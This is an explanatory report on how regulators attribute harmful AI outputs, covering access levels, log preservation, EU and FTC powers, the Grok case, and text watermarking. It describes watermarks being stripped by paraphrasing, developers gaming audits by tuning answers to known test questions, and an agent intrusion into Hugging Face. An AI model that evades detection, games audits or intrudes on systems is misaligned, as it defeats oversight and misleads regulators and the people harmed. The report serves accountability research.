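# How access to a deployed AI model affects regulators' ability to attribute its outputs

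## What attribution means and which kinds of access bear on it

Attributing an AI system's output means showing which model produced it, which business was running that model, and whose decisions led to the result. Regulators need attribution because a harmful output often reaches them as a screenshot or a forwarded message, with nothing that reliably identifies its source. How much they can establish depends largely on what the companies involved let them see.

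An investigator who starts from such an output has four questions to answer:

1. Which model, and which version of it, produced this?
2. Which operator (the business that runs an application built on the model) was running it?
3. Which account asked for it?
4. Whose choice caused it? The cause may lie in the original training, in fine-tuning (further training that changes an existing model), in the operator's standing instructions, in the settings, or in the user's prompt.

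An investigator can be sure of the answer to one question about attribution and have no evidence about the others. For example, they may know which model produced a text but not which of several hundred businesses was serving it.

### The parties and the supply chain

The provider develops the model and offers it to others. The operator builds an application on it, sometimes through a cloud company that resells access. The user types the prompt and may not be the person harmed. The overseer, a regulator or an outside expert acting for one, investigates from outside these companies. The EU AI Act uses different terms. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a business that uses an AI system under its own authority is a "deployer", and one that integrates a model into a system it supplies is a "downstream provider". "Operator" there covers almost everyone in the chain, including importers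 and distributors.

*AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a very simple supply chain in which one organisation trains a language model and a healthcare app developer fine-tunes it. In an extended version of this example, a pharmacy also rents the unchanged model from the provider, and a symptom checker rents it through a cloud reseller. A patient then posts a screenshot of dangerous dosage advice that doesn't show the app's name. The advice could have come from either the pharmacy or the symptom checker, because both run identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It could also have come from the healthcare app, if fine-tuning left that behaviour unchanged.

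AI supply chains can run through several companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map links between about 9,700 organisations. In one entry, ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence; in another, IBM rents OpenAI models when a client's application needs a larger one. A language model extracted these links. When the researchers checked a random 50 by hand, 45 were correct in every field, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that could no longer be checked. The map also leaves out private deals. An investigator can use it to list companies that might be responsible for an output, but it doesn't prove which company was running which model on a given day.

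Each company in the chain can also change how the model behaves. *Position is Power* (2025) looks at system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's own words. Any organisation in the chain can add one, often without the others knowing, so a business that notices biased answers cannot tell whether its own prompt, someone else's, or the combination caused them. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes how hard it is to prove each party's share of responsibility when one company supplies data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth deploys it and a user causes the harm.

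An "account" can belong to the operator or to one of the operator's users. The provider's customer is the operator, so the provider's records normally show the operator's account, and only the operator knows which user typed the prompt. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions in the world. The victim sees what the agent did but not which account was behind it, and the company hosting the model sees only the account and its requests. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in one of its own evaluations, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

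Establishing the source of an output does not settle who is legally liable for it, which is a separate, later question. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of how laws written for humans apply to a company's models and agents. However, the same work notes that the EU AI Act treats a downstream party that substantially modifies a high-risk system as that system's provider, so a finding about who changed the system can move legal duties from one company to another.

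### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature. If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gives about 87%, 12% and 2%. A setting called top-p then keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold. The software draws one of the remaining tokens at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A number called the seed determines the random draws.

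A model's output depends on its weights, on settings the operator may have chosen, and on chance. If an investigator repeats a prompt and gets a harmless answer, the model may still have produced the harmful output under investigation.

### The kinds of access

An overseer may have any mixture of the following:

- output only: the text itself, and whatever the recipient can say about how it arrived;
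- query access: the ability to send prompts to the live service and read its answers;
- log-probabilities: the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token;
- usage logs: stored requests and answers, with the account, time, model version and settings;
- decoding settings: the temperature, top-p, seed and similar rules in force for a request;
- weights: a copy of the model, or a means of running computations on it;
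- fine-tuning rights: permission to train the model further and observe what changes.

Researchers usually sort access by depth, using terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions that most later work starts from. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as sampling probabilities or the activity of some neurons. White-box access gives the auditor the full system, including its weights and the ability to fine-tune it. The paper separately defines "outside-the-box" access as access to information about how a company developed and deployed the system, such as source code, documentation, training data and internal test results.

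The depth of regulators' access to a model is a poor guide to how useful that access is for attribution. All customers of an unmodified model get answers from the same weights, so even a perfect copy of the weights doesn't show who was running the model or querying it at a given time. But regulators can identify the operator, account and model version from a single entry in a usage log, without access to the model's internals.

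Regulators may also examine the wrong weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that leading developers keep multiple checkpoints (saved versions of a model), fine-tunes for particular customers, and custom weights in customers' own data centres. The same checkpoint can behave differently if the system prompt, filters, tools or routing between models change. A regulator with the flagship model's weights may therefore have a different model from the one that caused the harm, or the right model without the instructions that triggered it. Weights are still very useful for other purposes, such as testing how probable a disputed text is under a candidate model or finding out whether fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour.

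### Is querying the model enough?

Casper and colleagues wrote about audits in general, but several of their objections to black-box access also apply to attribution. An outsider who can only send prompts cannot study the model separately from the filters around it, and so cannot tell which of them failed. A developer that knows the test questions can adjust the answers to those questions and leave the underlying flaw in place. Asking the model to explain itself is not much help, because language models' justifications tend not to match their actual reasoning. Outside-the-box records let an auditor trace a problem to the dataset or decision that caused it.

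Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that any meaningful audit needs at least black-box access, the ability to query a model. They point out that the same training data, training procedure or architecture can yield many different models, depending on the developer's other choices, so an auditor needs access to the finished model to learn how it behaves. Querying is the weakest form of such access. It is also cheap, it exposes few trade secrets, and an auditor can keep using the same test after the developer changes the design. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions, and that no form of access is better than the others in every respect.

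These positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient. But it seems doubtful that attribution requires it. An audit tests whether a system meets some standard, while attribution concerns one past event. Cen and Alur say that black-box evidence can be definitively attributed to the AI system. That is true of the system the auditor is querying, but the provider may have replaced it since the harm occurred. An investigator with complete and trustworthy logs might identify the model, the operator and the account without prompting the model.

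Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting presumption decides who has to produce evidence. A company has no incentive to disclose anything if the auditor must overturn a presumption that it complied, but it has a reason to open its records if it is presumed not to have complied. A provider that denies having produced a disputed text has much the same incentives.

### How the 2026 papers redraw the levels

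*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) keeps the 2024 scheme, which divides access into black-box, white-box and outside-the-box. Other recent papers divide access differently. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separate access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed for the work. They combine the three into levels running from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). *Frontier AI Auditing* has four levels of assurance and adds access to the organisation itself, including interviews with staff. At its second level, auditors also perform an attribution task by developing statistical signatures of models to confirm that the model they examined is the one the company deployed.

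*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) comes closest to an investigator's needs because it defines access levels by the evidence a person can obtain after an incident. Logs, system prompts and records of an agent's actions count as grey-box evidence, and weights and training data as white-box. In the paper's hypothetical running example, a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider, with white-box access, links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning data with high confidence. The firm reconstructs the deployment pathway from its logs with medium confidence. The outside regulator has only outputs, so it cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or its inputs, and it later learns that the provider has already updated the model.

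Dehghantanha and Homayoun stipulate the confidence grades in that story, and they say that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow across a body of real investigations. They also let the white-box investigator collect both the logs and the weights. A regulator who obtained only the weights would be less able than the firm to find the account.

| Kind of access | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun |
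|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | black | black | black |
| Log-probabilities | grey | grey | not named |
| Usage logs | not named | not named | grey |
| Control of sampling | not named | grey | not named |
| Weights | white | white | white |
| Fine-tuning rights | white | grey; white with a custom training objective | not named |

The first two schemes omit usage logs because they are meant for people testing what a model can do, rather than people tracing what it did. The schemes also use labels inconsistently. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes logits in its lowest level of access, which it calls black-box, whereas Charnock and colleagues count logits as grey-box. A regulator asking for "grey-box access" could therefore receive several different things, and would do better to name the records it wants. The EU's procedural text on evaluating general-purpose models, on EUR-Lex, takes a broadly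 similar approach. It says that access must suit the objectives of the evaluation and may include programming interfaces, source code, weights or hosting infrastructure. Timing also matters, because some of this evidence disappears within moments while some lasts for years.

### Weighing the evidence

Few of these kinds of access give certainty, so an investigator needs a way of saying how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. Forensic scientists use a rule from probability theory, which *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) sets out for disputed texts:

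posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how plausible one explanation is relative to another before considering the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

A hypothetical test reports a match for 95% of texts from the candidate model and 1% of texts from other models, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 95. If only two models could have produced the text and both are equally plausible, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 95 to 1, and the probability that the candidate is the source is about 99%. If the candidate is one of 1,000 equally plausible models, the prior odds are 1 to 999 and the same match gives posterior odds of 95 to 999, a probability of just under 9%. The probability is lower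 because the test would wrongly match about ten of the other 999 models if given one text from each.

The 1% deserves as much scrutiny as the 95%. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) defines the competing explanation as a source drawn at random from an alternative population, so someone must choose which other models belong in that population, and that choice can change the result. A raw similarity score cannot replace the ratio. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) notes that the leading methods for comparing texts typically produce scores, which need a separate calibration step before they can be read as likelihood ratios.

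The rule also shows why the four questions need separate evidence. Suppose the pharmacy and the symptom checker run the same model with the same instructions and settings. The dosage advice is then equally probable from either, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the odds do not change, however accurately a test can identify the model.

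## Preserving evidence and demanding access

Some evidence is so short-lived that an investigator has to decide what to save before deciding what to analyse. The investigator then needs a legal power that applies to whoever holds the rest.

### What to save first

RFC 3227, a digital forensics guideline written for internet engineers, advises investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with processor state and memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI systems in nine steps, ordered by the stages of running and training a model instead of by type of storage.

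| Order | Evidence | Prospects of saving it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory: the model's intermediate calculations on the chip | Usually needs monitoring tools installed before the incident |
| 2 | Assembled context window: the system prompt, user's prompt and retrieved documents as the model received them | Usually disappears with the request unless the software logged it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Needs a capture running at the time |
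| 4 | Memory of the computer that runs the serving software | Possible in principle, but few tools can interpret it |
| 5 | Serving and inference logs | Usually easy to copy, if they exist |
| 6 | Retrieval store: the documents the system looks things up in | Easy to copy, but the contents keep changing |
| 7 | Agent traces and agent memory | Depends on whether the operator's software records them |
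| 8 | Checkpoints and weights | Stable, for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data, pipeline and lineage | The most stable, but usually only the original developer has them |

The practical rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if a more durable item would prove more. Complaints reach regulators days or weeks after the event, and by then the first four kinds of evidence are gone unless somebody happened to record them. In most investigations, regulators therefore start with the logs.

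In the case of the patient with the screenshot of dangerous dosage advice, the investigator would first save the original conversation, if the app still shows it, along with the time, the app's name and any visible version number. The investigator would then ask the pharmacy and the symptom checker, preferably the same day, to freeze their logs and system prompts and to take a dated copy of any document store their applications search. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing such copies and keeping a custody record of who handled each item. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so a company and a regulator can later confirm that their copies match.

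Regulators should also send their request to the provider early, even though weights are near the bottom of the table, because a hosted model, unlike a disk seized by police, can change before they test it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun see a need for a tool that is still missing, which they call model version attestation. It would provide a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, configuration and retrieved material behind it.

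The longest-lasting evidence is often the hardest for outsiders to reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the "volatility reachability inversion". Weights and training data can be the best evidence of why a model misbehaved, but the provider usually keeps them, and the people who first notice the harm may have only the output.

This seems right for questions about cause, such as whether someone poisoned a dataset. It is less true for identifying the operator and the account, because the best evidence for those is in the serving logs, which are halfway down the table. How long the logs last depends largely on company policy and any legal duty to keep them. A regulator who spends the first month negotiating for weights may be securing the evidence least at risk while the relevant log entry expires. Evidence is also stable here only in the sense that it doesn't decay by itself. A company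 can delete a checkpoint in minutes, so even durable evidence may need a preservation order.

### What the Commission can demand from a model's provider

The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different applications. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers. The Office could only engage informally with providers until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them.

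The first step is a request for documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the AI Act already requires it to draw up, and for any other information needed to assess its compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that replies through its lawyers remains responsible for what they send.

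The "additional information" is probably more useful for attribution than the standard documentation, which describes a model in general. A list of the versions a provider was serving on a particular day seems to qualify, as long as the Commission can connect it to a possible breach of the provider's own duties.

The AI Office can also examine the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so to assess the provider's compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models), in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access through APIs (the interfaces through which other software sends requests to a model) or other technical means, including source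 code.

Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) allows for access to APIs, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. It also allows for internal access and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction.

Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees have, and the provider must make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds. This matters because some tests need thousands of answers from the same model, which would be impractical on an account with tight limits.

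Several of these could help with attribution. The hosting infrastructure may show which versions were in service and how the provider routed requests between them. An evaluator who can modify the system's state might remove a system prompt or disable a filter, then check whether the harmful answer persists, which would help show whose choice caused it. Usage logs are not on the list, which is open-ended, so the Commission could still ask for them, but it would have to explain why evaluating the model requires records of one customer's requests.

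Article 2 also lets the Commission require a provider to disable logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the evaluators' prompts and adjust the model's answers, a problem Casper and colleagues raised about audits. Disabling the logs makes this harder, though a provider might still recognise the evaluators' account as requests arrive.

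Without the provider's log, the Commission has no independent record of its tests, so it needs to keep its own complete record of prompts, settings and answers in case the provider disputes the findings. The power covers only the Commission's access, so it is no reason for the provider to stop logging customers' requests, which may be the best evidence about the original incident.

The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a prima facie breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. However, interim measures depend on a risk of harm to the public, and neither Article 91 nor Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to order a provider to preserve evidence.

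### When the operator answers to another authority

All of these powers apply to companies that provide general-purpose models, and they exist to check those companies' compliance or to study systemic risk. Finding the source of one harmful output is not a listed purpose. The powers don't apply to the pharmacy in the dosage example, which only rents its model.

The European Commission's *Article 75* page shows how the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law amending the AI Act, divides supervision of the applications. The AI Office alone supervises an AI system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and financial services. It also supervises systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Under the recitals of the Omnibus (European Parliament and Council,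 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), deployers outside the provider's group remain under national supervision. The pharmacy would therefore answer to a national market surveillance authority, while the AI Office supervises the company whose model the pharmacy rents.

The AI Office has its strongest powers where one group controls both the model and the application. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal books for the duration of an inspection. They can also order a company to give access to its AI system, explain it, and retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance. Articles 91 and 92 don't include the power to order retention. Where one group controls both the model and the application, officials might obtain the weights, the system prompt and the logs in one inspection. The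 limits are mostly practical. The right of entry stops at the EU's borders, some countries require a judge's authorisation, and a company may decline to answer a "simple request", as opposed to a formal decision.

National authorities have different powers. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems (those the Act treats as sensitive, such as some used in medicine, hiring and credit). They can see source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The financial supervisor is normally the authority for high-risk systems that financial institutions use in their regulated services.

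The Omnibus temporarily weakens this. It postpones the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As a result, an authority can ask for documentation that the Act may not yet require the company to have written.

A less prominent part of Article 74 may be more useful for attribution. It applies Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products, to every AI system that the Act covers, high-risk or not. Under that law, authorities can require relevant information about a product's supply chain and about who owns a website, and they can acquire samples under a cover identity. Article 74 allows them to do the sampling remotely, which for a chatbot could mean using it as an ordinary customer would. An investigator could use supply-chain information to find out whose model the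 pharmacy was renting, without examining the model's weights.

Difficulties arise when a case involves more than one authority. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help after making all appropriate efforts to get that information itself. The Office must reply within 30 days with whatever information it considers relevant to whether the system complies with the Act. Some logs may not last that long, and information that would identify the source of an output may not be relevant to compliance.

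A national authority can also ask the AI Office to look into a system that the Office alone supervises, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. But the request must name the provider or deployer, which an authority with only an anonymous screenshot is still trying to identify. Members of the public can use the AI Office's complaints tool, described in PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. But the tool handles only systems that the Office alone supervises, and a patient is unlikely to know whether an app and its model come from the same corporate group.

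### The Grok case

The investigation of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, shows how preservation and access have worked in a large recent case. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload a photograph of a real person and have Grok undress or sexualise that person, and the victims included children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

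The Commission's first step was to preserve evidence. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*. The order widened an earlier one about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content, and did not itself open an investigation. Preserving evidence first is sensible forensic practice, but the order couldn't recover any prompts or logs from December that X had already deleted.

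The European Commission then opened a formal investigation on 26 January. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an inquiry into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform in the EU, and whether it submitted the risk report required before launching features with a critical impact on those risks. According to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*, the Commission can request further information, carry out inspections and impose interim measures, and Ireland's media regulator is assisting.

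Vergnolle still treated the outcome as undecided on 3 December 2026. The retention order expires at the end of that month unless the Commission extends it, so X's duty to keep the evidence could end before the case does. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), was still publishing updates on its own Grok investigation in October.

No regulator appears to have publicly identified the model version that made the images. The Commission's announcement refers only to "Grok's functionalities". Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of the service but doesn't name a responsible version either. Vergnolle also points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok.

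The Commission may not need access to a particular version of Grok. Its case concerns X's duties as a platform, and X had to assess Grok's risks whichever version was running. Users made their requests on X, so there was little doubt about which service had produced the images. Because attribution was easy here, the case is weak evidence of how regulators would cope with an unlabelled image from an unknown app.

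The version would matter more under the EU's new ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in December 2026, too late to cover the original images. According to the Omnibus recitals, a provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended to make such images, or one that lacks adequate safeguards when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. To show that an outcome was reproducible, an investigator would want the model and its filters as they stood at the time.

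Under the same recitals, authorities can use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees. The Commission could therefore hold records identifying the version but be unable to use them in a second case against the same company.

### The FTC's demands in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has gone mainly for company records. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Such demands are a form of subpoena, which the agency uses to gather evidence before possible litigation. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, reported that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for:

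- documents about security incidents;
- documents about safeguarding practices;
- marketing materials;
- documents detailing privacy policies.

The agency also planned to compel testimony from executives and later send demands to other AI organisations. Curi's report mentions no demand for weights, query access or customers' logs, though demands of that length could easily contain requests the source didn't describe.

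The FTC's requests suit the law it enforces, which covers unfair and deceptive practices. To show that a company misled consumers, the agency can compare the company's advertising with what its staff knew about the product, and may never need to trace a particular output. The incident documents could still help with attribution. A company's internal report on an intrusion by one of its models may well identify the model version, the account and the dates, because its engineers had to find these out. An outside investigator using that report would be relying on what the company says about itself, so the demands to other organisations could provide a useful check.

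### Disclosure in product liability cases

Someone harmed by an AI product may soon be able to get evidence without waiting for a regulator. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under Article 9, claimants can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence if they present enough facts and evidence to make their compensation claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters when the evidence is a database of model requests.

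If a defendant fails to disclose evidence, Article 10 requires courts to presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. Similarly, Cen and Alur argue that companies facing audits have a reason to open their records if withholding them counts against the company.

The disclosure rules help less with finding the defendant, because a claimant has to sue somebody before the court can order that party to disclose anything. Under the directive, if no responsible company in the EU can be found, a distributor can become liable itself unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. A patient who knows which shop supplied the app could use this rule to trace the supply chain, but it would not help someone who has only a forwarded screenshot.

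The evidence must also still exist, because Article 9 covers only what the defendant has at its disposal. If the defendant routinely deletes logs after 30 days, the relevant log will be gone before most claims get to court. The court may presume that the product was defective, which would help the patient win compensation but wouldn't reveal which model wrote the advice.

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs claims about earlier products. It has no comparable disclosure rule, so for a while many claimants will depend on whatever disclosure national courts already allow.

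## What the output alone can show

An investigator can start testing the harmful output while the companies are still preserving their logs. The text may contain a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern added by the provider's software. If the output arrived as a file, it may carry signed metadata about its origin. Its style may also resemble that of a known model. These clues can point to a model or a provider, but they seldom show which operator ran the model, and they identify an account only if the watermark or metadata includes that information.

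### How a green-list watermark works

The best-known text watermark, KGW, changes how the software picks each token. *XMark* (2026) sets out the method:

1. The software computes a hash from a secret key and the previous token, and uses it as a seed.
2. The seed determines a random split of the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The green list holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ (gamma).
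3. The software adds a small amount, δ (delta), to the logit of every green token, then samples as usual.
4. The chosen token becomes the "previous token" for the next step, so the split keeps changing.

Readers don't notice the mark because there are usually several acceptable next words, and the software only makes the green ones more likely. A larger δ makes the mark easier to detect but can make the writing worse.

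To test a text, a detector uses the same key to rebuild the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on it. Text written without the key should contain green tokens at about the rate γ, by chance. The detector measures the excess with

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

where g is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens.

Suppose a 200-token answer contains 130 green tokens and γ is 0.5. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Roughly one in 90,000 texts with no connection to the key would score that high.

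This is strong evidence that much of the text came from software using that key. The odds that the provider is the source also depend on the prior odds, so they aren't necessarily 90,000 to 1. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, so it counts the same evidence more than once when a text repeats a phrase.

The score applies to the text as a whole. If someone copied the dosage advice and changed "10 mg" to "100 mg", only a token or two would change colour and z would stay close to 4.2. The watermark would correctly link the text to the provider, even though someone else wrote the dangerous number. This is another reason to save the original conversation.

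### A forensic evaluation of three watermarks

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) asked whether watermark evidence is good enough for a court. Their July 2026 evaluation covered KGW, a variant called Unigram that uses the same green list throughout, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text, Google's watermark. For each method, they generated 30 marked texts of 50 tokens and had a small language model paraphrase each one up to 15 times. They kept the 846 paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning but changed enough of the wording.

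| Result | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text, open-source version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts missed before any paraphrasing | 21 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Detections lost after paraphrasing | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Paraphrased human-written texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

Only one detection in 200 survived paraphrasing. Tamim and Khan also cite a larger study, WaterPark, in which a single paraphrase by ChatGPT reduced detection to below 30% for every method tested. The finding that paraphrasing makes detection much less reliable therefore looks solid.

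The misses before paraphrasing probably have more to do with text length. Tamim and Khan set the threshold for KGW and Unigram at a z-score of 4. With γ at 0.5, a 50-token text needs at least 40 green tokens to reach it. In WaterPark, SynthID's detection rate on unaltered text was 99.8%. Tamim and Khan acknowledge that their texts were short and that they didn't test Google's own production system.

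Paraphrasing can remove a watermark, which matters most if it happens before the text reaches the investigator, for example when a fraudster rewords a model's output to hide its source. A defence lawyer could paraphrase the disputed text in court to show that the watermark disappears, but that seems less damaging because the original exhibit still has its mark. A patient who screenshots bad advice has no reason to reword it, so in that case the bigger problem is that detectors can miss watermarks in short texts.

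False positives greatly weaken a match as evidence. The SynthID configuration detected 20% of its own marked texts and flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones, which gives a match a likelihood ratio of only about 3.7. One of the wrongly flagged texts was a standard typing-test sentence. Moving the detection threshold by 10% changed 93.6% of the verdicts, so the ratio would depend heavily on the chosen threshold. A negative result is also weak evidence. KGW missed 70% of marked texts and flagged no unmarked ones, so failing to find a mark has a likelihood ratio of about 0.7.

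Tamim and Khan then scored the methods against the Daubert factors, which US federal judges use to decide whether to admit expert evidence:

| Daubert factor | Result for all three methods |
|---|---|
| Can experts test the method? | Pass |
| Has it been through peer review and publication? | Pass |
| Does it have a known error rate? | Fail |
| Do standards control its use? | Fail |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | Partial: in research but not in forensic practice |

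The methods failed on error rates because the measured rates were high and varied with the attack and configuration. EU courts use different admissibility rules, but a European regulator would still need to know how often a detector is wrong on texts like the one in dispute. Relying on a checklist is risky. On Tamim and Khan's 60-point readiness score, Unigram reached the 40 points needed for "conditionally ready" despite missing 83% of its marked texts.

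### Comparing a watermark with a complete ledger

Identifying a detector's mistakes requires knowing the correct attribution. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, propose defining this with a ledger, a complete log of every prompt a provider's model has received and every response it has given. A fixed rule is applied to the ledger to determine whether a text is attributable to that provider.

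The rule can't just search the ledger for the text, because a user could put a page of *The Hobbit* there by telling the model to copy it out. Song and Shahabi therefore require soundness, meaning that text chosen in advance must almost never count as the provider's, even if someone tries to plant it. This also rules out common phrases. The remaining text is so unlikely to arise twice that it would almost never count as the output of two different providers, even if they run the same model.

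This rule is too strict for a regulator in one respect. If a user dictates a harmful text and the model repeats it, the regulator still wants to know that the model produced it and that the prompt was the cause. The rule does reflect a real difficulty with short, predictable answers. Many sources could produce "take one tablet twice a day", and a watermark has little effect on such a sentence because the model gives nearly all the probability to one word at each step.

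Song and Shahabi don't expect providers to keep a ledger for this purpose, because transcripts contain private data, some services promise not to retain them, and public checking would require a shared, constantly updated copy. A watermark replaces the ledger with a key that the provider fixes at the start. Song and Shahabi call a watermark faithful if its detector gives the same answer as the ledger rule, except with negligible probability. This must hold even when someone with access to both the model and the detector searches for a text on which the detector and the ledger rule disagree.

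Earlier work usually guaranteed only that a detector wouldn't flag text written independently of the key. Song and Shahabi consider this too narrow, since few people can now avoid all contact with watermarked models. They show that existing techniques can meet the full definition for an artificial model whose output resembles coin flips. For ordinary language models, they describe a way to alter marked text enough that it no longer counts as the provider's under the ledger rule, though the detector still flags it. A positive detection is therefore weaker evidence than finding the output in the provider's real logs.

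### Why the mark usually stops at the provider

If a provider uses one watermark key for its whole service, all its customers' outputs carry the same mark. Detecting it in the dosage advice would therefore not show whether the advice came from the pharmacy or the symptom checker. The healthcare app is different because it has its own fine-tuned copy of the model. The sampling software adds a green-list watermark, so if the app runs its copy on its own servers, it has to add a watermark itself. The provider's detector might then find nothing, even though the provider trained the original model.

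Providers could give each operator a separate key. The detector would test a text against every key and report any match, but each added key raises the chance of an accidental match. At a threshold of about 4.2, an unmarked text tested against 10,000 keys has about a 10% chance of matching at least one. The provider would need a higher threshold, and therefore longer texts. A key issued to a cloud reseller would identify only the reseller, unless the reseller had a separate key for each of its customers, including the symptom checker.

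A provider can also hide a message in the text. *PVMark* (2025) distinguishes zero-bit watermarks, which show only whether a mark is present, from multi-bit watermarks, which carry information such as an owner's identity. *SAEMark* (2025) gives model version, generation time and user ID as examples of such information. A 32-bit message has about 4.3 billion possible values, enough to give every customer of a large provider a unique number.

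Recent results are better than Tamim and Khan's tests of older methods might suggest. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a match rate of 89.8% for 32-bit messages in 200-token texts, and 86.0% for 16-bit messages after an attack replaced 10% of the tokens. *HiMark* (2026) reports 90.01% extraction accuracy for 32 bits in 300 tokens, even after paraphrasing. A regulator should ask whether such figures count whole messages or single bits. At 90% accuracy per bit, with independent errors, all 32 bits would be right only about 3% of the time, and a single wrong bit could point to the wrong customer.

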